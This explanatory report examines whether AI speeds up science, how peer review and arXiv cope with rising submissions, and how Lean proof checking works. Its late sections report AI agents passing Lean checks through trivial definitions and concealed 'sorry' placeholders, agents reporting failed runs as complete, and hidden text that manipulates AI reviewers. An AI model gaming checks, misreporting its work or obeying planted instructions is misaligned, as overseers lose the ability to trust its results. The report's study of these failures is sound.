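Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At that time, AI was slowing down the developers in METR's first trial, though they were a different group.

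Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. If AI saves a scientist eight hours a week but checking takes more than two, the net saving is less than six.

The amount of code people write can be just as misleading. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that if the code was of equal quality, each researcher's effective output had more than doubled, which is a large gain but far less than eightfold. Others at METR disagree with the estimate. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research in October 2026.

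### Finding results that hold up

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collects direct counts of some discoveries up to August 2026. These counts don't rely on papers or on people's impressions of their own speed.

The sharpest increase was in the number of security flaws found in software. OpenSSL's developers, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six flaws in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, about 11 times the 2025 rate. Disclosures for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, rose from nine in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026, about eight times the rate. People or companies using AI found most of the extra flaws in both projects. The flaws were real, but many were minor, and 12 of the 15 AI-related ones at cURL had the lowest severity rating.

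METR also found some acceleration in mathematics, where people used AI to solve three problems from five well-known lists during 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which a counterexample disproved in three or more dimensions. METR considers these three solutions only weak evidence of a speed-up.

METR found no clear acceleration in the search for more efficient algorithms. It tracked seven long-running efforts, including the chess program Stockfish, which volunteers have improved at a fairly steady rate since 2013. Contributors have credited a language model in exactly one change to Stockfish, which made the program 0.6% faster. AI has also set a record in a contest to train an image-recognition system as quickly as possible. It cut the previous time by about 23%, which was not an unusually large improvement for the contest.

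This is puzzling, since AI companies have announced many efficiency gains of their own. METR suggests that companies may keep their best algorithms secret, that people may have spent far more on finding security flaws, or that AI may be better at some kinds of problem than others. Anyone can measure whether a chess program has become stronger by having it play thousands of games, so the common explanation that AI advances fastest where results are easy to check doesn't account for the difference.

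In most of science nobody can count discoveries this way, and the evidence about quality is mixed. Brand found that the error rate of mathematical theorems has not fallen since 2022. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing used to be a sign that a paper would get published. But among papers with signs of AI, journals and conferences were less likely to accept those with more complex writing, because easier writing had made weak papers look more like strong ones.

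Automated research can produce far more results than turn out to be useful. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a partly automated search through 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which flagged 212 possible solutions. Graders examined 200 of these and found 63 correct and 13 meaningful. Counting the flagged solutions would therefore have overstated the number of meaningful results about fifteenfold. Gusev and Bernal Neira also describe a more successful system, Google's ScientistTwo, which reportedly improved on published machine-learning methods in 86 of 107 problems. The average cost was about $3,800 per problem in the cases its builders priced. Human reviewers read 33 of its papers and rated them about as highly as accepted conference papers. Its problems came with programs that scored each attempt automatically, which most research doesn't have.

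### The steps that stay slow

Even a sound result takes time to reach people who can use it, and much of that time is outside AI's reach. Suppose a project takes ten months. Reading, planning, analysis and writing take six of them, and AI does this work ten times faster. The other four months are laboratory work, which takes as long as before. The project now takes 4.6 months, so it is about 2.2 times faster. The general formula is

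speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s),

where f is the share of the time that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. In the example, this is 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. If AI did its share instantly, the project would still be only 2.5 times faster. At that point, cutting the laboratory work from four months to two would help far more than buying a better model.

In medicine, a larger share of the time goes to steps that AI doesn't speed up much. Suppose a drug takes ten years to go from an idea to approval, with two years spent on design and analysis and eight on animal studies, clinical trials and regulatory review. If AI makes design and analysis ten times faster, the whole process still takes 8.2 years, which is only about 1.2 times faster. A trial that measures survival five years after treatment takes at least five years, however quickly AI designed the drug.

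The Purdue runs fit this pattern, since the agents' catalysis proposals have not yet been tested in a laboratory. Across arXiv as a whole, Contaldi found that the 2026 increase was largest in mathematics and mostly small in experimental fields. But in the only available survey, economists and social scientists used AI coding agents more than mathematicians did, so adoption doesn't explain the difference.

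The formula describes how long one project takes, but a laboratory can run several at once. If agents plan the next experiment while the current one is running, the laboratory in the example could finish a project every four months instead of every ten. That is again a gain of 2.5 times, and a larger gain would require more equipment and staff, or robots. The formula also leaves out the possibility that AI could choose better experiments. If half as many drug candidates failed in trials, patients would get more new drugs from the same number of trials, even if no single trial ended sooner. In medicine, this may matter more than faster paperwork.

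Security flaws offer a rare measure of how quickly people, in this case attackers, put new knowledge to use. METR quotes figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the number of known flaws grew 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew 10%. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the number exploited may still catch up.

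### Could more papers slow science down?

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that extra output could do harm, whereas all of the above assumes it is at worst useless. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed.

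Progress is hard to measure, so researchers rely on several indirect signs. The number of papers that redirect their field has stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers has soared. Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades of the twentieth century rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite the huge growth in funding. In 1970, about 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only about half were.

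Narayanan and Kapoor think overproduction of papers may be one of the causes, because researchers can read only so much. Someone who reads 200 papers a year in a field that publishes 2,000 reads a tenth of them. If the field grows to 20,000, the same person reads one in a hundred, and the sensible response is to read the papers everyone else already cites. An unfamiliar idea then has less chance of finding readers, so working on one becomes riskier. Universities add to the problem by judging researchers on how many papers they publish. Narayanan and Kapoor compare giving these researchers AI to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth.

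Errors could slow science too. Narayanan and Kapoor report that older kinds of machine learning led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. They also cite a review of more than 400 papers on using AI to diagnose COVID-19. Those papers came out quickly, but the review found that none had produced a tool doctors could use.

The direct evidence on whether AI narrows researchers' attention conflicts. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding by Hao and colleagues that AI use goes with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics studied and a 22% fall in scientists' engagement with one another's work. Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite in what people read. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened more books and newer papers than those who came from Google. That comparison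 doesn't depend on the disputed method of determining when authors adopted AI.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from "more papers, same progress" to "more papers cause slower progress". If the easy discoveries were running out, scientists would also need more papers for each breakthrough, and the extra papers would be a symptom of the slowdown rather than its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that new fields keep opening up with easy problems of their own, so a shortage of easy discoveries can explain only part of the slowdown. They also admit that their measures are flawed. By one of these measures, AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is not disruptive.

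AI's effect on science depends on why science is slow. If researchers have too many papers to read, AI that writes more of them will slow science further. If the remaining problems are hard, AI that can solve hard problems should help, and in mathematics it has started to. The warning is most convincing in fields like medical diagnosis, where a paper can look finished long before anyone learns whether it is right.

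## Are the people who check research keeping up?

The people who check research are coping with the number of papers, mostly by recruiting more reviewers, rejecting weak papers sooner and limiting how many papers people can submit. Whether they still catch as many errors is much less certain, because hardly anyone has measured this.

Authors should check a paper first. In fields where preprints are common, such as physics, mathematics and computer science, the moderators of a preprint archive often look at it next. Journal or conference editors and referees then check it. AI has added work at every stage, but not equally.

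### What authors check

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, included a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. Nearly half used AI every day. Among those who said it saved them time overall, the average saving was just under seven hours a week. As Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) points out, this average leaves out everyone who saved no time, so it overstates the benefit to scientists in general.

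Scientists spend some of the time they save with AI checking its output. In the survey, 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking, and Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% spent more than a tenth. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. That might be plenty for a few graphs and a literature search, but Gusev and Bernal Neira allowed three working days for each item in the Purdue backlog. The survey shows that most of these scientists check AI output, but it doesn't measure how many errors they miss. Hall adds that the scientists came from online panels, which may have included too many frequent AI users.

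In the same survey, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise, which seems a sensible way to use limited attention. They may also have checked output from the other two thirds, since rerunning code or opening a cited paper leaves no trace in the chat. Some follow-ups only asked for a revision and so weren't checks. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

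### If the author hasn't looked

When authors can't read everything their agents produce, referees become the first people to check the work. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that "no amount of second looks replaces" the authors' first look.

If authors stop checking their own work, many more errors can be published even when referees work as well as before. Suppose a project starts with ten major errors, and an author who spends months on it finds eight. If a referee then finds 30% of the remaining two, which is roughly the rate the BMJ trials suggest, an average of 1.4 errors survive. If the author never checks, all ten errors reach the referee and an average of seven survive, five times as many. Even if referees found errors independently of each other, which they don't, it would take six of them to get back to the old level.

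So extra reviewers could in principle make up for the lack of checking by the author, but no journal could provide that many for every paper. The comparison also assumes that AI makes as many errors in a first draft as a person does. If the agents' draft contained only two errors, the referee would leave the same 1.4 as before, and the author's absence would do no harm. The Purdue drafts may have had that few errors, though most of them still lacked a human reader.

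Besides removing errors, authors can tell a referee which steps were difficult, which data they threw away and which result surprised them. An author who hasn't read the paper can only pass such questions on to the AI system that wrote it. The system may well answer correctly, but the referee is then relying on the same system whose work is under review.

### Preprints

Volunteer moderators at arXiv are often the next people to look at papers in physics, mathematics and computer science. In *Volunteer Moderators*, the archive describes their job as a quick check that each submission is in the right subject area and likely to interest professional researchers. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes online. Moderators don't referee papers, so their approval has never been evidence that a result is correct.

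Even this light check has become a burden. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, growing by an average of just under 10% a year, then roughly doubled again in two years, growing by 40% a year. arXiv has hundreds of moderators. If there were 300 and they shared the work evenly, each would have handled about 69 submissions in September 2024 and 135 in September 2026.

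The submissions of September 2026 also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about 22 for every 100 papers. Without that rate for earlier years, we can't tell whether the typical paper now generates more tickets or there are just more papers.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors who submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. He said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv had already tightened its rules several times. In late 2025 it stopped taking computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author; before that, an academic email address had been enough. In May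 it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work.

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit at most two papers per calendar month and have at most three active submissions at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI. At two submissions each per month, the two Purdue researchers would need six months to post their 22 complete drafts.

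Avasthi (2026), a supporter of preprints, objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the hours that volunteers can spare. Avasthi thinks that arXiv, having noticed that people can no longer read everything, should have built better tools for moderators instead of asking scientists to slow down. The rule also affects the wrong people. It counts only the person who submits a paper, so a business that sells fake papers can rotate its submitters, while a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work may have to wait. Rejected papers count toward the limit too, which could discourage authors from submitting anything unusual.

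The complaint about targeting is convincing, especially since Dietterich says that a minority causes the trouble. The broader complaint goes too far, because scientists can still do the work and post papers elsewhere. The limit restricts how much of arXiv's moderators' time they can use, and somebody has to ration that time if the tools aren't ready. It also gives authors a reason to read their own papers and choose the best ones, which restores a little of the missing first look. Avasthi proposes instead to handle papers faster if they come with their raw data, code and a record of what AI did, and to have machines check whether the statistics match the data. That might work well, but somebody would still have to build it.

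The limit has not reduced total submissions so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September. Because October has an extra day, the daily rate rose by only about 1%. The total is a poor test of the policy, since most of the growth may come from people who submit one or two papers a month. A better test would be whether moderators now spend less time on bad papers and good ones are posted sooner, but one month of data is not enough to tell.

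### Conferences

Conferences can respond to growth in submissions by recruiting more reviewers, as AAAI, a large AI conference, did for its 2026 meeting. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions from 75,000 authors. The number of submissions had about doubled from the previous year, and the program committee, which oversees the reviewing, tripled to 28,000 members.

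AAAI's committee grew faster than the number of submissions, from roughly one member for every 1.6 submissions to about one for each. After the organizers removed submissions that broke the rules, 22,977 papers remained, and each received at least two human reviews and one from an AI system. Two reviews per paper comes to about 46,000 human reviews, or between one and two per member.

But even if everyone from the previous year returned, about two thirds of the committee was new. Newcomers aren't necessarily worse at finding errors, and training made little difference to referees in the BMJ trials, but three times as many members may not provide three times as much expertise. Some members may also leave part of the reading to AI, and a conference can't see how many hours they spend on it themselves. Verma cites a survey in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI tools while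 reviewing papers.

AAAI could also recruit reviewers from its 75,000 authors, who outnumbered committee members by more than two to one. But this helps only as long as the growth in papers comes from more people writing them, rather than from the same people writing more.

### Journals

The management journal *Organization Science* has unusually good figures from before and after ChatGPT's release. Its editorial *More Versus Better* (2026) analyzes 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews since 2021. Submissions rose by 42% after the release, and *More Versus Better, Part III*, by the journal's AI Task Force, attributes most of the increase to AI-generated writing of lower quality than human writing.

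Editors desk-rejected (refused without sending to referees) nearly 70% of the papers that relied heavily on AI, compared with 44% of those written without it, according to Newport's *Easy is Overrated*. The editors didn't know which papers were which, because the journal estimated AI use only afterwards. The journal invited authors to revise and resubmit 11.9% of papers with little or no AI writing and 3.2% of those where AI wrote at least 70% of the text, according to The Brighter Side of News' *AI is flooding peer review*. This step usually comes before acceptance. Together, the figures give a rough idea of what happens to 100 papers of each kind.

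| For every 100 submissions | Little or no AI writing | Mostly AI writing |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by editors at once | 44 | about 70 |
| Sent to referees | 56 | about 30 |
| Invited to revise | about 12 | about 3 |
| Papers refereed for each invitation | about 5 | about 9 |

Editors' quick rejections shielded referees from most of the extra papers. If the journal used to receive 100 papers and now receives 142, with the extra 42 all mostly written by AI, editors have 42% more papers to sort. But they send only 12 or 13 of the extra papers to referees, who previously had 56, so the referees' load rises by less than a quarter. Referees also find fewer papers worth revising for the same effort, because only about one in nine of the AI-written papers they read qualifies.

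These comparisons don't show that AI makes a given paper worse, because authors with weaker ideas may use it more. The software that estimates AI use also makes mistakes. Random mistakes would make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the true gap could be larger. But if the software tends to mistake clumsy human prose for AI writing, that alone would create a gap. Either way, the editors faced 42% more papers.

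Referees at the journal have also started using AI. The task force found some AI involvement in over 30% of reviews, so a rise in completed reviews doesn't necessarily mean that people are reading more.

Data from many journals suggest that editors elsewhere are also rejecting more papers early. *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026), a guest post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, reports that desk rejections grew 72% between 2022 and 2025, while all decisions on submissions grew 43%. Desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49, which implies that acceptances grew by only about 17%. Most of the additional papers were not accepted, at least not by the journal that made the decision.

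### Is publishing getting slower and worse?

H. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, argued in a July 2026 editorial that AI is making scientific publishing slower, worse and more expensive. Submissions to *Science* and other journals are rising, and more of them contain errors that AI introduced, such as references to papers that don't exist. Software can spot some of these errors, but a person has to interpret each automated report, write to the authors and decide what to do. If a tool flags 300 of a journal's 1,000 submissions and each flag takes 20 minutes to resolve, the editors have 100 more hours of work, though the checks may still be worthwhile.

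Zhao Bin of Fudan University translated the editorial into Chinese and answered it with ten objections in Huxiu's *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (2026). The most damaging is that Thorp gives no figures for how many more papers *Science* rejects because of AI, how often its tools raise false alarms, how many fraudulent papers got through or how much time AI has saved editors. Zhao also argues that publishing was slow and expensive long before AI. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2013 study that found papers took an average of nine to eighteen months, depending on the field, to go from submission to publication.

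Zhao also objects that universities cause the surge in submissions by demanding papers, and that AI only makes the papers easier to write. This is probably right about the motive, but it doesn't help editors much, because the demand existed before AI and submissions didn't arrive in these numbers. Zhao also wants the work of checking weighed against all the labor that AI saves elsewhere in science, and by that measure science as a whole could easily save more time than it loses. But the scientist who saves seven hours a week and the referee who loses an evening are often different people, and the scientist doesn't have to spend the saved hours on reviewing.

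Thorp's description of the work fits what arXiv and *Organization Science* report. "Slower" and "worse" are harder to establish. *Organization Science* has shown that it receives worse papers, which doesn't mean that it publishes worse ones.

### Sorting what is correct from what matters

Editors can reject a paper in minutes if its weaknesses are visible, but AI is making them harder to see. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace (*Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions*, 2026) that AI makes articles sound better than their arguments are. In mathematics, a wrong proof can look as professional as a correct one, and a correct proof may still be worth very little.

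The clearest example is the screening of 700 Erdős problems, in which graders examined 200 candidate solutions and found that 63 were correct but only 13 were meaningful. A correct solution can still be pointless if, for example, it exploits careless wording that makes the problem trivial. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that most of the 13 were rediscoveries of known solutions, which leaves at most six new ones. If each candidate took two hours to grade, all 200 would take 400 hours, or at least 67 hours for each new solution.

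The rediscoveries have some value, since mathematicians learn from them that a problem is no longer open. A more accurate AI system would produce fewer wrong proofs, so graders would waste less time on those. But accuracy alone wouldn't have removed the other 50 correct solutions. Somebody has to know what Erdős was really asking to reject one of them, and know the literature to recognize a rediscovery.

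Another project cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into the same shortage of experts. Its system extracted about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers, and automated grading reduced its output to 77 results. Experts reviewed only fifteen of these, one of which later turned out to be already known. The other 62 might be excellent, but experts had not yet reviewed them.

### Are more errors getting through?

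Whether more submissions lead to more published errors depends on the mix of good and bad papers and how well editors and referees tell them apart. A journal that accepts the same number of papers from a larger pool might even publish better ones.

Suppose a journal receives 500 sound papers and 500 flawed ones, and accepts 20% of the sound ones and 4% of the flawed ones. It publishes 100 sound papers and 20 flawed ones, so about 17% of what it publishes is flawed. If submissions double and the mix stays the same, that share stays at 17%, although the number of flawed papers doubles. If all 1,000 extra papers are flawed, the journal publishes 60 flawed papers alongside the same 100 sound ones, and the share rises to 37.5% even though the referees are no worse at their job. To keep the share at 17%, they would have to let through only one flawed paper in 75 instead of one in 25.

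Authors can also send a rejected paper to another journal. A flawed paper with a 4% chance of acceptance at each journal has about a one-in-three chance of getting into at least one of ten. AI makes resubmitting easier, since it can reformat a manuscript and rewrite the cover letter in minutes. Some of the growth in submissions may therefore come from the same papers being resubmitted.

The smallest journals may be the most exposed to rising submissions. The Scholarly Kitchen's guest writer found that journals with fewer than 15 submissions a quarter in 2025 received 81% more in the first quarter of 2026, while those with more than 1,500 received 20% more. The writer cautions that legitimate growth could also produce this pattern. The pattern is also statistically expected, because some of the journals with very few submissions in 2025 had just had a bad year and would have recovered anyway.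 An 81% rise at a journal with ten submissions is only eight more papers, but eight weak papers could easily overwhelm a journal with one part-time editor.

The available measurements of errors in accepted papers don't settle whether the people who check research are keeping up. Retractions are the most obvious measure, and Gusev and Bernal Neira put them at a few in every thousand papers at most. But a paper is retracted only if someone notices an error and the journal acts on it, so retractions could fall while errors increase if readers are overloaded. Planted-error trials and the large replication projects measure accuracy more directly, but they describe refereeing before the surge. Brand found that the error rate of mathematical theorems has not fallen since 2022, but this finding covers one field and comes from preprints, many of which had not been refereed. Thorp reports that some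 invented references have been published but doesn't say how many.

The missing evidence is a comparison of papers accepted before and after the surge, with the same experts checking both sets without knowing the dates. Repeating the BMJ trial with today's referees would be even better, because it would show whether they find fewer errors now that they have more papers to read. It would also help to know how long referees spend on each paper and how much of the reading they leave to AI.

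Comparing published papers from two periods would take a lot of work. Researchers would need to check around 300 papers from each period to have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share with a serious error. At three working days a paper, checking all 600 would take 1,800 days, or about eight years for one expert.

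## Can machines check research without people losing control of it?

Machines can do much of the checking that people have no time for, and people keep control as long as someone makes sure the machines checked the right thing. Mathematics is the strongest case, because a program can confirm a proof without anyone having to trust its author or follow its argument. In most other fields, the checker is another AI system, which may make the same mistakes as the system that did the work.

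### How a proof assistant works

Lean, the proof assistant that mathematicians use most, checks every step of a proof down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Hales has a personal reason to value this, because referees could not certify his proof of the Kepler conjecture.

A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even shows how Lean works. The author first writes the claim in Lean's language, which requires an exact definition of "even", in this case 2 times some whole number. The proof then shows that if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n). Lean breaks this down into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against the rules of logic. If the author had mistakenly written 2mn instead of 2(m + n), the kernel would have rejected the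 proof.

One step uses the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). The author can cite this rule without proving it because it is already in Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics. Hales says the library has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors.

The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it, so even an AI agent with a record of cheating can produce one that people can rely on. Checking a proof this way takes only computing time, even if finding it took years of ingenuity.

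The labor of writing proofs as code used to be the obstacle to checking them by machine. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took people about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It is the claim that certain points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read it.

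Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four things they established:

1. The statement is correct. The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced the formal statement, more than a year before the proof, so nobody worded it to suit Alpöge.
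2. The code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported this.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

The fourth point matters because a proof checker is itself software. Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through, and its creator described it in August 2026. An AI system that tries millions of approaches might come across such a bug without anyone intending it. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to get past several separately written checkers. Two of them come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

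*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes another check, run on computers at the University of Waterloo, that found no errors in any of the proof's 175,187 files. Although Rubinstein ran it with Claude Code, an agent made by the company whose AI had found the proof, the agent only operated the checking programs. Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the work, and others reached the same result on their own machines.

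On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. At the same ten seconds a line, a person could read it in about five weeks, though understanding it would take much more than reading it.

Ordinary researchers can still lack the computing power to check a proof by machine. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard, explains how to judge claims that a proof has been machine-checked. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A check that outsiders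 can run only on the author's equipment is less independent than it looks. The Riemann hypothesis didn't have this problem, because so many people compiled the code themselves.

### Finding errors in old proofs

Machine checking can also give people more oversight than they had before. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its original proof filled about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, so few people could claim to have checked all of it.

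Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the theorem's proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean over 24 days. The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints or a missing condition, but 34 of the Lean version's departures from those articles were noteworthy.

The most serious one concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that nothing is missing from the list. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the theorem's 1986 proof depended on an assertion that has counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it another way. But mathematicians had relied on it for 40 years without peer review revealing the fault in the original proof.

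### Did it prove the right thing?

Lean can verify that a proof supports a statement, but not that the statement is what people meant. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 10 ends in 7. This claim is true only because there are no even primes greater than 10, so it is uninformative.

The same flaw is much harder to see in a statement with pages of definitions. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a formal proof in kinetic theory, the study of systems with very many particles, that depended on a class of test functions. Lean accepted the proof, but a human reviewer noticed that the class contained only the function that is zero everywhere, so the statement held trivially. They also cite a 2026 audit of the problem sets researchers use to test AI systems in Lean. It found hundreds of defects, including other statements whose conditions nothing can meet.

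Some mistakes in a statement show up when someone tries to prove it. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but doesn't exclude 0, which Lean counts as a natural number. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and any attempt to prove it will fail. An empty statement is more dangerous because it is easier to prove than the intended one.

The classification of finite simple groups shows how much people may still have to read. Buzzard points out on Xena that the formal statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. Buzzard considers Axiom's success in proving the statement by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

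That evidence helps catch one kind of mistake. If a definition left out a group that belongs on the list, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But a definition that was too broad could make the theorem easier to prove, and a successful proof would not reveal the mistake. Someone still has to read the 5,600 lines, but at a minute a line, one expert could finish in under three weeks. That is much less work than reading the 43.1 million lines of proof.

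People can also overestimate what a correct statement covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in around 38 of the 290 cases with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who assumed it did would have been wrong about one time in eight.

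### Shortcuts

AI agents sometimes get a proof accepted without doing what their users wanted. In one swarm of agents in 2026, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. For example, an agent asked to prove that a program sorts lists could define "sorted" so that every list counts as sorted, and the proof would be valid even if the program didn't sort anything.

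Another shortcut uses "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean assume a result without proof. Mathematicians use it openly in unfinished proofs. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports an audit of three AI provers on four sets of problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model from 2025, appeared to solve 44 university competition problems with the study's own search method. Nineteen of those proofs depended on the placeholder, although they compiled and a search of the code for "sorry" found nothing. The share was similar with simpler methods, at 8 of 18.

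The second shortcut is easy to catch because Lean can list every assumption behind a proof. Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A shortcut in a definition doesn't appear on that list, because it changes what the statement means but leaves the proof valid. The remedy is for someone other than the prover to write the statement, or at least read it closely. The Riemann hypothesis was a favorable case because experts had already settled the statement. When an agent chooses its own problem and writes its own definitions, people have more to check.

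One reason for caution about formalizing all of mathematics quickly is that a faulty definition in a widely used library could affect thousands of later proofs, even if each proof follows logically from that definition. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal but warn that a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

### Fields without proofs

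Most research makes claims that nobody can prove from axioms. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the available checks by strength. Formal proofs come first, followed by programs that anyone can run and by physical experiments, with an AI model's opinion near the bottom. Others can time a program that an agent claims to have made faster, but if the agent claims that a job-training scheme raised wages, they may have to judge whether the comparison was fair.

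Even where people could rerun the work, they often lack the materials to do so. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records of runs needed to reproduce a result. Without those, a reader can't easily tell whether a system improved on earlier methods or its reported result was just the luckiest of 50 attempts.

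The agents' own reports are a poor substitute for checking their work. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 test on scientific workflows that included ten models in the same agent program. Three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

AI reviewers are more useful, especially for checks that human referees rarely have time to make. In one 2026 study that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, an agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of the papers. In another, researchers planted failures in program runs, and automated verifiers with access to the logs found nearly all of them. An audit of 1,814 references in papers by Google's ScientistTwo, which checks references as it works, found no invented ones.

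The same verifiers were worse at noticing mismatches between a paper and its code. Agents that reviewed student projects in 2026 reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. In a September 2026 test, 18 models judged whether papers were novel and often reached the right verdict without sound evidence. All 18 were older than the models in the Purdue runs, so newer models may do better.

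There are signs that AI models can help people check research quickly. Alessandro Masullo also wrote a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which another mathematician made public at about the same time as Alpöge's. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models pointed out problems in Masullo's draft within hours. A human referee could hardly have read it in that time. This is only one case, and it doesn't show how many errors the models would miss in a better paper.

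Authors can also mislead an AI reviewer in ways that wouldn't work on a person. Researchers showed in 2025 that text hidden in a submission could manipulate a model's review. An author might put an instruction to recommend acceptance in white letters on a white page. A journal can remove hidden text before review, but a 2024 study found that models also tend to rate their own output too highly, which is harder to correct for. An author who writes with the same model that reviews the paper may get an advantage without trying to cheat.

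### Nine reviewers, two votes

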